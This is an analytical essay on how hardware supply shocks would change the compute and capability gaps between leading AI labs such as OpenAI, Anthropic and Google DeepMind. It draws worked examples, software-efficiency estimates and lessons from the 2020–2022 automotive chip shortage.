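# How hardware supply shocks would change the gap between leading and lagging AI labs

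## What the gap is and what can interrupt the supply of chips

AI labs train and run their models on AI chips, which are processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few other companies design for this work. The computing power available to a lab (its compute) limits how large a model it can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers it can serve. A hardware supply shock is a sudden shortfall in new AI chips. War, an earthquake, an export ban or a surge in demand could cause one. Any of these would affect labs unequally, because some have several times more compute than others and some have contracts for future deliveries that their rivals lack.

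People disagree about whether such a shock would widen or narrow the gap between leading and lagging labs. One view is that scarcity preserves the existing order. When deliveries stop, a lab keeps its installed compute (the chips already running in data centers), while a rival that planned to take the lead by buying chips can't get them. Long contracts also make it harder to catch up. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a think-tank report on the present shortage, buyers have often reserved chip and memory production so far ahead that nobody can get additional capacity at any price.

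The opposite answer is that scarcity stalls the leaders, whose progress has rested on multiplying compute every year. A lagging lab without new chips can still copy published methods, train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation) or raise its software efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, contains part of this argument. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's stock of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they can no longer increase their share, Epoch argues, their growth will depend on total chip output and could slow. But Epoch does not predict that others would then catch up, and it sees no reason to expect a "wall". Even flat spending would enlarge the stock of chips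 for years, newer chips would be better, and both leading and lagging labs can do research on a fixed amount of compute.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "gap", which covers three different measurements.

### Compute, quality and months

A gap in compute is a ratio, such as one lab having twice the computing power of another. A gap in model quality is a difference in scores on the same tests. A gap in time is the number of months since the leader first had models as good as the laggard's are now.

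The gaps in compute, model quality and time need not move together. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. At that pace, a lab seven points behind is six months behind. If a chip shock halved every lab's pace, the same seven points would soon amount to a year, even though the ratio of compute and the difference in quality had not changed.

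The gap in test scores also depends on the test. On September 30, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later it changed several of the tests in its index, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the new version, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 12 points, up from 3. A claim that a shock "closed the gap by five points" would therefore mean little without the name of the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) measures the gap in time instead, and estimates that open-weight models trailed by about four months in the first half of 2026.

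### Who leads in models and who leads in compute

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each lead at least one ranking of AI models. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place a day later, with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design and finance. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led and Fable 5.2 came seventh on Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, according to the Chinese weekly summary *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026).

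The compute figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They include all the compute a lab used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025, whether on its own or rented chips.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
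| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The lab itself, now part of SpaceX |

An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The notes to Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* describe the result as an imperfect proxy, because real performance differs from the specifications on paper, sometimes by a lot. Epoch's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, on a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times.

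The ranges matter as much as the medians because only OpenAI, of the five labs, has published its capacity over time (0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025). For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch has to guess how the parent company divides its chips among the AI lab, advertising, cloud customers and other uses. OpenAI may well have had less compute than DeepMind, but it almost certainly had more than Anthropic.

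The compute figures are for December 2025 and the rankings are for November 2026, and labs added a lot of compute in between, so we can't conclude that Anthropic reached the top of one index with two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and outside forecasters in Epoch AI's May article expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis alone now has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI used in total a year earlier, though SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other labs.

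Google is the better evidence that having more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. It owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and DeepMind was the largest user of compute or close to it. Yet for most of 2026 Google didn't have a leading model. It returned to the top three labs on the Artificial Analysis index only at the end of September, with a model that scored 23 points above its previous one outside the smaller Flash class.

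### Owners, renters and the compute that the labs do not use

Most labs in the table do not own their chips. The owners are mainly the hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), which have the largest data centers. Epoch AI estimates that these five held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta owned about 2.3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly everything they used.

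Owning and renting chips expose a lab to different risks. A company that owns its chips can move them from other work, such as ad recommendations, to its AI lab when new ones stop coming. Google has many it could move, since it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes serving Gemini to companies and renting compute to outsiders. A renter is guaranteed only what its contracts cover, and when they expire it must bid again at the market price. The company it rents from may also be a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic.

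Much of the world's AI compute is outside the five labs. The median estimates of their compute add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working if the delay is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two, which would put the labs' share at 38% or 51%. Using slightly older estimates, Epoch judged that the share was probably less than half. Smaller developers, open-weight models and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds likely use much of the rest.

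This headroom matters to the dispute between lock-in and stalling. If deliveries stopped, a lab with enough money could keep growing by outbidding other users for existing chips, but only for a while. In Epoch's illustration, two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total use about 80% of it within five years.

### How fast the stock grows

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A newer figure, from its dashboard as updated in November 2026, covers only the chips sold each quarter. Their combined compute has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6 times in 2023. The two figures are compatible, but if quarterly sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the total must gradually slow toward that rate.

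When the world's stock of compute multiplies by 3.3 in a year, about 70% of what exists at the end of the year arrived during it. A lab that grows at the same rate as the world's stock expects the next twelve months of deliveries to add more than twice the compute it has now. Losing a year's deliveries would therefore set it back far more than it would a company in an industry that replaces a tenth of its machines annually, and contracts for next year's chips may matter more than owning this year's.

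### From design to data center

Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Most of these companies have no chip factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For nearly all leading AI chips, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts the wafers into individual processors. To print the finest features, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

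SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. The memory business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but price crashes ruined most of them. HBM takes three or four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so when a factory switches to it, phone and computer makers lose much more memory than AI buyers gain.

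TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. For nearly every major AI chip, this step uses a TSMC process called CoWoS. Other companies then build the chips into servers and install them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took it about three months, and later cut that to weeks. The building must be ready before installation, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

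The timing of these steps determines how quickly a shock reaches the labs. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the processors about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Chips would therefore keep shipping for around four months after wafer production stopped, or around two months after packaging stopped, and the shortage would reach the labs later still because chips take time to install. Repair is much slower, since a new chip factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS.

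Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated the steps are, using the index that American competition authorities apply to mergers. The index adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Market | Concentration index |
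|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |

The labs compete in the least concentrated of these markets and depend on the most concentrated ones. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing an input altogether, because each input is such a small part of the final cost that a higher price hardly matters. This is convincing for gallium, one of the minerals in the study, but less so for HBM, which Epoch describes as the most expensive component of an AI chip.

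The main bottleneck has also changed from year to year. Packaging limited production in 2023, and electricity for data centers was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers outside China used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, so they could still get more processors by outbidding phone makers. By 2026 that option had largely gone. TSMC's most advanced lines for AI chips were running near or above their planned capacity, and its next generation of production had no free slots until after 2028. TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply would not meet demand before 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. CNAS attributes the shortage partly to caution by TSMC and the memory makers, which invested less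 in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because earlier booms had left them with idle factories.

### Halts, shortages and targeted cuts

In a supply halt, new chip deliveries stop altogether. The AI industry has never been through one, and the nearest scenario is a war or blockade that cuts off Taiwan. Each lab would then have only its installed compute, any chips still in the pipeline, and whatever compute it could outbid other users for.

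In a shortage, which is a milder event, deliveries continue but fall short of what buyers want at current prices. Total compute may still grow very fast, and it roughly tripled in 2025. The gap between labs then depends on who gets the new chips. The shortages of 2020–2022 and 2023–2024 show how suppliers chose among their customers. In the current shortage, OpenAI has tried to secure memory in advance, Google has struggled to get enough of its own chips made, and Anthropic has rented compute from rivals.

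A targeted cut stops or limits deliveries to one group of buyers while others keep buying. The main example is US export controls on China, whose companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips. Such a cut widens the compute gap almost automatically, because the targeted labs lose deliveries and other buyers can use the freed factory capacity. When sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia gave the production slots to a newer chip for American buyers. In a halt, nobody gains this way. China's experience under the controls can therefore show how labs cope with too few chips, but we can learn little from it about what happens when their competitors run short too.

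## A worked example of how supply cuts change a lead

In this invented example, lab A has 60 units of compute and lab B has 40. Over the next year, A expects 90 more units and B expects 110, so without a supply cut each would have 150. The table shows each lab's compute at the end of the year after different supply cuts.

| What happens to the year's 200 units | Lab A | Lab B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
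| All arrive | 150 | 150 | Level |
| None arrive | 60 | 40 | 1.5 to 1 for A |
| Half arrive, in proportion to orders | 105 | 95 | 1.1 to 1 for A |
| Half arrive, and suppliers fill A's order first | 150 | 50 | 3 to 1 for A |
| Half arrive, and suppliers fill B's order first | 60 | 140 | 2.3 to 1 for B |
| Three-quarters arrive, and suppliers fill A's order first | 150 | 100 | 1.5 to 1 for A |

In a total halt, A keeps its lead of 1.5 to 1 but ends up with less than half the compute it had planned for. It does better than B because it held 60% of the two labs' installed compute but expected only 45% of the deliveries. For any two labs, a halt favors the one with a larger share of the installed compute than of the coming deliveries, which is always the one that planned to grow more slowly. A halt can therefore also hurt the leading lab. If A had expected 140 of the 200 units, it would have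 finished the year 2 to 1 ahead, and a halt would have reduced that lead to 1.5 to 1.

Losing half the deliveries changes the lead little if suppliers divide the rest in proportion to orders, but a great deal if they fill one lab's order first. Which lab suppliers serve first can therefore matter more than the size of the cut. If they serve A first, losing a quarter of the deliveries gives A the same lead as losing all of them. A's lead is largest, at 3.75 to 1, when exactly 90 units arrive and A gets them all. A deeper cut reduces A's own deliveries too, so a lab that is served first gains more on its rivals in a moderate shortage than when deliveries stop entirely.

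The example leaves out all other users of chips. Real labs could outbid those users to rent existing chips, which would favor the richer lab, whatever its share of installed compute.

### Which real labs a halt would help

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic looked much like labs A and B. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic about 1.4, which gave OpenAI 58% of the pair's total. If both were to reach 5.5 gigawatts by the end of the year, in line with the outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI would receive only 47% of the additions. A halt in new supply in January 2026 would therefore have preserved a lead that OpenAI was otherwise expected to lose within the year. OpenAI's actual lead may have been larger. The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's,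 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

It is less clear which lab a halt at the start of 2027 would favor. In *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, OpenAI will grow slightly faster than Anthropic in 2027, so a halt would slightly favor Anthropic. If it means 10, a halt would favor OpenAI.

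Over a longer horizon, a halt appears to help Anthropic instead. OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, more than five times its expected capacity now. Anthropic's contracts total about 16 gigawatts, roughly three times its capacity, according to a count by The Information cited in *IPO前的军备竞赛* (龙玥, 2026). But this compares OpenAI's target with Anthropic's signed contracts, and Anthropic has years to sign more. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing faster, at about 4 times a year compared with OpenAI's 3, as Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). If those rates continued, OpenAI would again have more to gain from a halt.

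### Chips already on their way

Installed compute would keep growing for a while after deliveries stopped. By Epoch AI's estimates, 4 to 8 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. They would have come online even if no more chips had shipped, raising the world's running compute by 25% to 67%.

Installing the chips that are still waiting when a halt begins would shrink A's lead. Suppose A and B own these chips in the same 45-to-55 proportion as the year's planned deliveries. If the chips add a quarter to the two labs' combined compute, A ends up ahead by 71 to 54, or 1.3 to 1. If they add two-thirds, A's lead falls to 90 to 77, or less than 1.2 to 1, so B would make up much of the gap after the halt had begun.

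A lab also needs finished data centers to house its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for small data centers of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are running late, as Uko reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (2026). A lab with finished buildings could use the last chips it received before a supply cut while a rival's sat in storage. The five hyperscalers own over 70% of AI compute, so they probably also own most of the chips awaiting installation. Where contracts allow, they could choose whether those chips go to their own labs or to their tenants.

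If chip deliveries halted, contracts for future chips would be worth much less to a lab than chips it already had. Anthropic has agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors will release the money for these systems in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. If deliveries stopped halfway through, Anthropic would have half the leased capacity and a claim on the rest.

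### How many months a compute lead is worth

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so it doubled about every six months. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Growing 2.8 times takes one and a half doublings, which means that SpaceXAI was about nine months behind if it could grow at OpenAI's pace. The general formula for the delay in years is

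ln(ratio of compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

Given the uncertainty in both labs' compute, the true delay could be anywhere from five to twelve months.

Slower growth makes every delay longer. The table compares fourfold growth with growth of 2.5 times a year, the rate at which the combined power of newly sold chips has been rising since 2024.

| Lab | OpenAI's compute lead, December 2025 | Delay at 4 times a year | Delay at 2.5 times a year |
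|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.1 to 1 | Under 1 month | About 1 month |
| Anthropic | 1.5 to 1 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.75 to 1 | 5 months | 7 months |
| SpaceXAI | 2.8 to 1 | 9 months | 14 months |

If chip supply halts, the growth factor is one, so its logarithm is zero and the delay becomes infinite. Once the last chips awaiting installation are running, a lagging lab can't reach the leader's compute by waiting.

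### How fast software could make up the difference

Better software lets a lab do more with the chips it has. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year and that SpaceXAI starts with software as good as OpenAI's. SpaceXAI would then need a 2.8-fold improvement to do with its own chips what OpenAI can do now, which would take about eleven months.

The rate of three times a year is an assumption, and the latest published estimate is somewhat lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which studies whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, gives a central estimate for efficiency progress of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5 times. That rate would raise the eleven months to fourteen. The estimates range from 1.5 times a year, which would give thirty months, to 7.5 times, which would give six.

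Tadepalli's figure is a weighted average of four earlier estimates. Half the weight goes to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the price of running open-weight models at a fixed test score and finds that it falls by a factor of about 3 a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three estimates concern training. Two are close to a factor of 2.5 a year, and the third, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of compute, is just 9% a year.

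Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a guess of 10 times a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls.

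| Estimate of software progress | Yearly gain | Time to make up a 2.8-to-1 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 3 times | 11 months |
| Tadepalli, central estimate | 2.5 times | 14 months |
| Tadepalli, range | 1.5 to 7.5 times | 30 to 6 months |
| Amodei | 4 times | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2 to 50 times | 18 to 3 months |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 times | 3 months |
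| Gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09 times | More than 11 years |

The estimates range from three months to eleven years, partly because labs rarely publish how much compute they used and tests go out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions in compute of anywhere from 2 to 400 times, but the paper considers this method unreliable. Many estimates also assume that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. This is a serious flaw when comparing labs, and correcting it could make some estimates up to nine times slower.

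MIRI's figure has a different weakness. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that it depends mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Later models could therefore match them with much less compute. This is a good reason not to use 60 as a general rate of software progress. But it also means that a leader with inefficient methods is easy to catch, which matters if the leader in compute is not the leader in software.

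The 9% estimate raises the most important question about a halt, which is whether software would still improve quickly if compute stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains the study measured. Much of the apparently steady progress in software may therefore come from one or two old inventions that became more useful as training runs grew. Those gains would stop if runs could no longer grow.

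I would not put much weight on the eleven-year figure, though. The study's experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs it extrapolates to, and it leaves out better training data and improvements made after initial training. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A halt also doesn't immediately cap the size of a training run, because a lab can give one run more of its chips or let it run for longer.

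### Why the leader gets better too

A lagging lab that reaches the leader's present level may still be behind, since the leader can use better software too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of performance because it takes less compute (the access effect), but the developers with the most compute also move ahead because the same compute yields a better model (the performance effect).

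Both the access effect and the performance effect have been large. As an example of the access effect, better software and cheaper hardware cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect shows up in OpenAI's models. Its gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better on a test of general knowledge than its GPT-3 from 2020, though both took about the same compute to train.

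In a halt, only software progress continues. If software improves 2.5 times a year for both A and B, then after about five months B can do with its 40 units what A could do with 60 when the halt began, but by then A can do what would have taken 90. After a year, A can do what would have taken 150 units at the start, and B what would have taken 100. B has gained capabilities that only A had before, but A is still ahead by 1.5 to 1.

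Software progress therefore makes the delay finite rather than endless, but still longer than before the halt. When OpenAI's compute grows fourfold a year and its software improves 2.5-fold, its effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a 2.8-to-1 lead equals about five months of progress. If compute stops growing and only software improves, the same lead equals about fourteen months.

By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's 1.5-to-1 compute advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 equals a lead of two months. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a gap of just under two months at the recent pace of progress. The match is probably luck. Anthropic was ahead on the index's software-engineering tests, 167 to 164, which a calculation from compute alone would not have predicted.

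### When the gap in capability narrows anyway

The gap in capability between two labs can shrink even if the ratio of their compute stays fixed, as long as extra compute has diminishing returns. Suppose A gets 20% of the questions on a test wrong and B gets 26% wrong, and better software halves both labs' errors every year. The gap falls from 6 percentage points to 3 after one year and 1.5 after two. Pilz and colleagues call the limit of this process a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute can improve them very little.

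Even near a ceiling, B would make 30% more errors than A, which would be enough to lose in some kinds of work. Pilz and colleagues give trading and lawsuits as examples, where a small advantage over an opponent can decide who gets the money. Leading models also show little sign of being near a general ceiling. Scores on individual tests approach the maximum, but Epoch AI's index has kept rising.

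Copying can narrow the gap faster, but only the part that comes from software. Suppose B's methods are half as efficient as A's when the halt begins. A then leads 3 to 1 overall, by a factor of 1.5 in chips and 2 in methods. If B copies all of A's methods, A still leads 1.5 to 1. Distillation might take B further, since a model trained on a stronger model's outputs can need far less compute than the original did. Most of the evidence on how far this goes comes from Chinese labs. To overtake A, B needs better methods than A has. If A and B began the halt with equally good methods, and B tripled its efficiency in a year while A doubled its own, they would be level at the end of the year.

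If those rates are reversed, A's lead grows from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1. This could easily happen if the leader keeps its discoveries private. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs. They also expected leaders to pull away by spending more and more on compute. A supply halt would stop this, except where leaders could rent compute from others.

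Finding better methods also takes compute. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of models. If finding the next improvement depends mainly on experiments, the lab with more chips has an advantage in software too. It could increase that advantage by moving compute from serving customers to research, although its rivals could do the same.

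It is still unclear whether researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and above one if either can largely replace the other. Tadepalli cites work by Whitfill and Wu that estimates it at 2.58 when all research compute counts as the input, and at about zero when only experiments at the scale of the largest models count. A lagging lab could make up for much of its chip shortage by hiring researchers if the elasticity is 2.58, but if it is zero, more researchers wouldn't help without more chips, and the leader's advantage would compound.

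The past pace of software progress also depended on fast hiring. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year during the period Tadepalli uses, and compute was growing too. Tadepalli's central estimate is that doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, but the range extends well below and well above that. At the low end, progress with a fixed staff and fixed chips would slow down, and the fourteen-month figure would be too optimistic for SpaceXAI.

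### Short halts, long halts and the queue afterwards

A three-month halt would do little to the gap by itself. Chips awaiting installation would cover part of the halt, and software would improve by only about a quarter in that time. In the two-lab example, with deliveries spread evenly over the year, the labs would together lose 50 of the 200 units they expected. If suppliers then divided the remaining deliveries as planned, A would end the year ahead by 127.5 to 122.5, and B would catch up three months late. If factories had kept working and only shipping had stopped, suppliers could send out the backlog, and B might still catch up on time.

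The order in which suppliers clear the queue could matter more than the three-month interruption. If they filled A's order for the year before B's, A would end up with 150 units and B with 100, the same 1.5-to-1 lead A would have after a year-long halt. If they filled B's order first, B would end up with 150.

In a halt of several years, some installed chips would fail. Epoch AI doesn't subtract worn-out chips from its totals, because AI chips generally last several years and new deliveries far outnumber the old ones. If the world's compute has been growing 3.3 times a year, only about 9% of it is more than two years old when a halt begins, so losses would be small at first. They would be large later, and labs with older chips would lose them sooner. Rental contracts would also expire. Anthropic's five-year lease on its TPU systems would protect it for longer than a one-year contract would,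 but only for the systems that had arrived.

A long halt also gives automated research time to affect the lead. AI models that do research need chips to run on, so the lab with the most installed compute can run the most of them. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research kept accelerating even though neither chips nor human staff increased. Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability, because the data are too poor. If research did keep accelerating, an initial lead in compute could become a much larger lead in models. But researchers working in parallel, human or not, often duplicate each other's work, so 1.5 times as many would produce less than 1.5 times the progress.

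A's lead could still disappear soon after supply resumed. A is ahead by 20 units, and before the halt the two labs together were due to receive 200 a year. If deliveries returned to that rate and all went to B, it would catch up in about five weeks. If they were split as originally planned, it would take a year. But factories damaged in a war or an earthquake might restart at a tenth of their former output. B would then need a year to catch up even if it received every chip, and ten years if it received only its planned share.

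## Who was served first in the chip shortages of 2020–2022 and 2023–2024

In the two-lab example, losing half of a year's chips could leave the labs almost level or give one a 3-to-1 lead, depending on whose order suppliers filled first. Two recent shortages show how suppliers choose. From 2020 to 2022, carmakers ran short of simple chips that cost a few dollars each. In 2023 and 2024, AI companies ran short of Nvidia's H100, which cost tens of thousands of dollars.

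### How carmakers lost their place in the queue

Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected a slump and canceled their chip orders. Chip factories gave the capacity to other customers, mainly in electronics, where lockdowns had pushed up demand. Car sales then recovered, but according to CNAS, the carmakers couldn't get their old capacity back.

Harman, a maker of audio and driver-assistance systems for cars, was short of chips by November 2020. Shirouzu reported in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* that the scarcest were microcontrollers, which run functions such as braking, steering and ignition. A car can't leave the factory without these chips, even though they aren't advanced.

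Chipmakers had little room to produce more. Their factories ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, which drew on more than 150 responses from chip producers and buyers. Fires, winter storms and pandemic closures stopped some plants. For the chips that were hardest to get, the median buyer's stock fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021, so a two-week closure of a chip plant in Asia could shut an American factory.

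In September 2021 the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast that the shortage would cut that year's car production by 7.7 million vehicles and carmakers' revenue by $210 billion, about twice its May forecast (*Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion*, 2021). That is about $27,000 in revenue per lost vehicle, so a carmaker would have paid many times the usual few dollars for a missing chip, but chipmakers had already committed their full output to other customers. A rich AI lab that orders late could face the same problem.

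The shortage ended in a glut. Customers had ordered more chips than they needed, often by placing the same order twice, to be sure of getting enough. Chipmakers expanded to meet these orders, but demand turned out to be lower, and CNAS reports that this left them with idle capacity and large losses.

### Why Toyota kept building cars

After the earthquake and tsunami of 2011, Toyota needed six months to get production outside Japan back to normal. It therefore drew up a list of 500 parts that needed a secure supply and required its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. Toyota paid for the stockpile by returning part of the price cuts it normally demands from suppliers every year. Under an agreement with Toyota, the supplier Harman also had to put Toyota first and keep at least four months' worth of chips.

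Toyota also kept a database of its suppliers and their suppliers, which cut the time it needed to locate the source of a disruption from two weeks to 12 hours, according to Fortune (2021). It used several suppliers at once for some parts.

By May 2021 General Motors had cut production by 278,000 vehicles, and Volkswagen, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had also slowed or stopped some production. Toyota's American plants ran at close to 90% of capacity through June. In 2021 Toyota sold 2.3 million vehicles in the United States and GM sold 2.2 million (Barrett, *How Toyota's unorthodox supply-chain model helped it top General Motors*, 2022). GM had led US sales every year since 1931, including 2020, when it sold about 2.5 million vehicles and Toyota sold about 2.1 million.

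Toyota's advantage didn't last. In August 2021 it announced a 40% cut in its planned worldwide production for September, and The Japan Times (2021) reported the following month that carmakers were using up their stockpiles while other industries had no chips to spare. After a year behind Toyota in the United States, GM took back first place in 2022, with about 2.3 million sales to Toyota's 2.1 million. Worldwide, Toyota was already the largest carmaker when the shortage began, so the order there didn't change.

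Ford and GM didn't set up direct partnerships with chipmakers until late 2021, about a year into the shortage. Toyota, by contrast, had opened its own chip plant in 1989 and run it for three decades before transferring it to Denso, a supplier it partly owns.

Tesla instead redesigned its electronics around the chips it could get and rewrote the software to match. Its deliveries rose from about 500,000 cars in 2020 to about 936,000 in 2021. Tesla was also expanding a new factory in Shanghai, so the redesign doesn't explain all of the increase.

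An AI lab would find both methods harder to copy. It can redesign its software to run on Google's or Amazon's chips instead of Nvidia's, but all of these chips need high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's packaging, so switching doesn't help when those are scarce. Stockpiling is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a cloud company that bought its chips one quarter early would have billions of dollars' worth of hardware sitting idle.

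Labs have a large advantage over carmakers, though, because they can keep using the chips they have already installed when deliveries stop. A carmaker's chips leave the factory in its cars, so its production stops soon after chip deliveries do.

### What a contract secures when a supplier cannot deliver

A purchase contract normally entitles the buyer to delivery or damages, but in a disaster the buyer may get neither. Many supply contracts include a force majeure clause, which lists events, such as wars, earthquakes and government orders, that excuse late or missing deliveries. Some clauses only postpone delivery, while others let the parties cancel if the disruption lasts too long.

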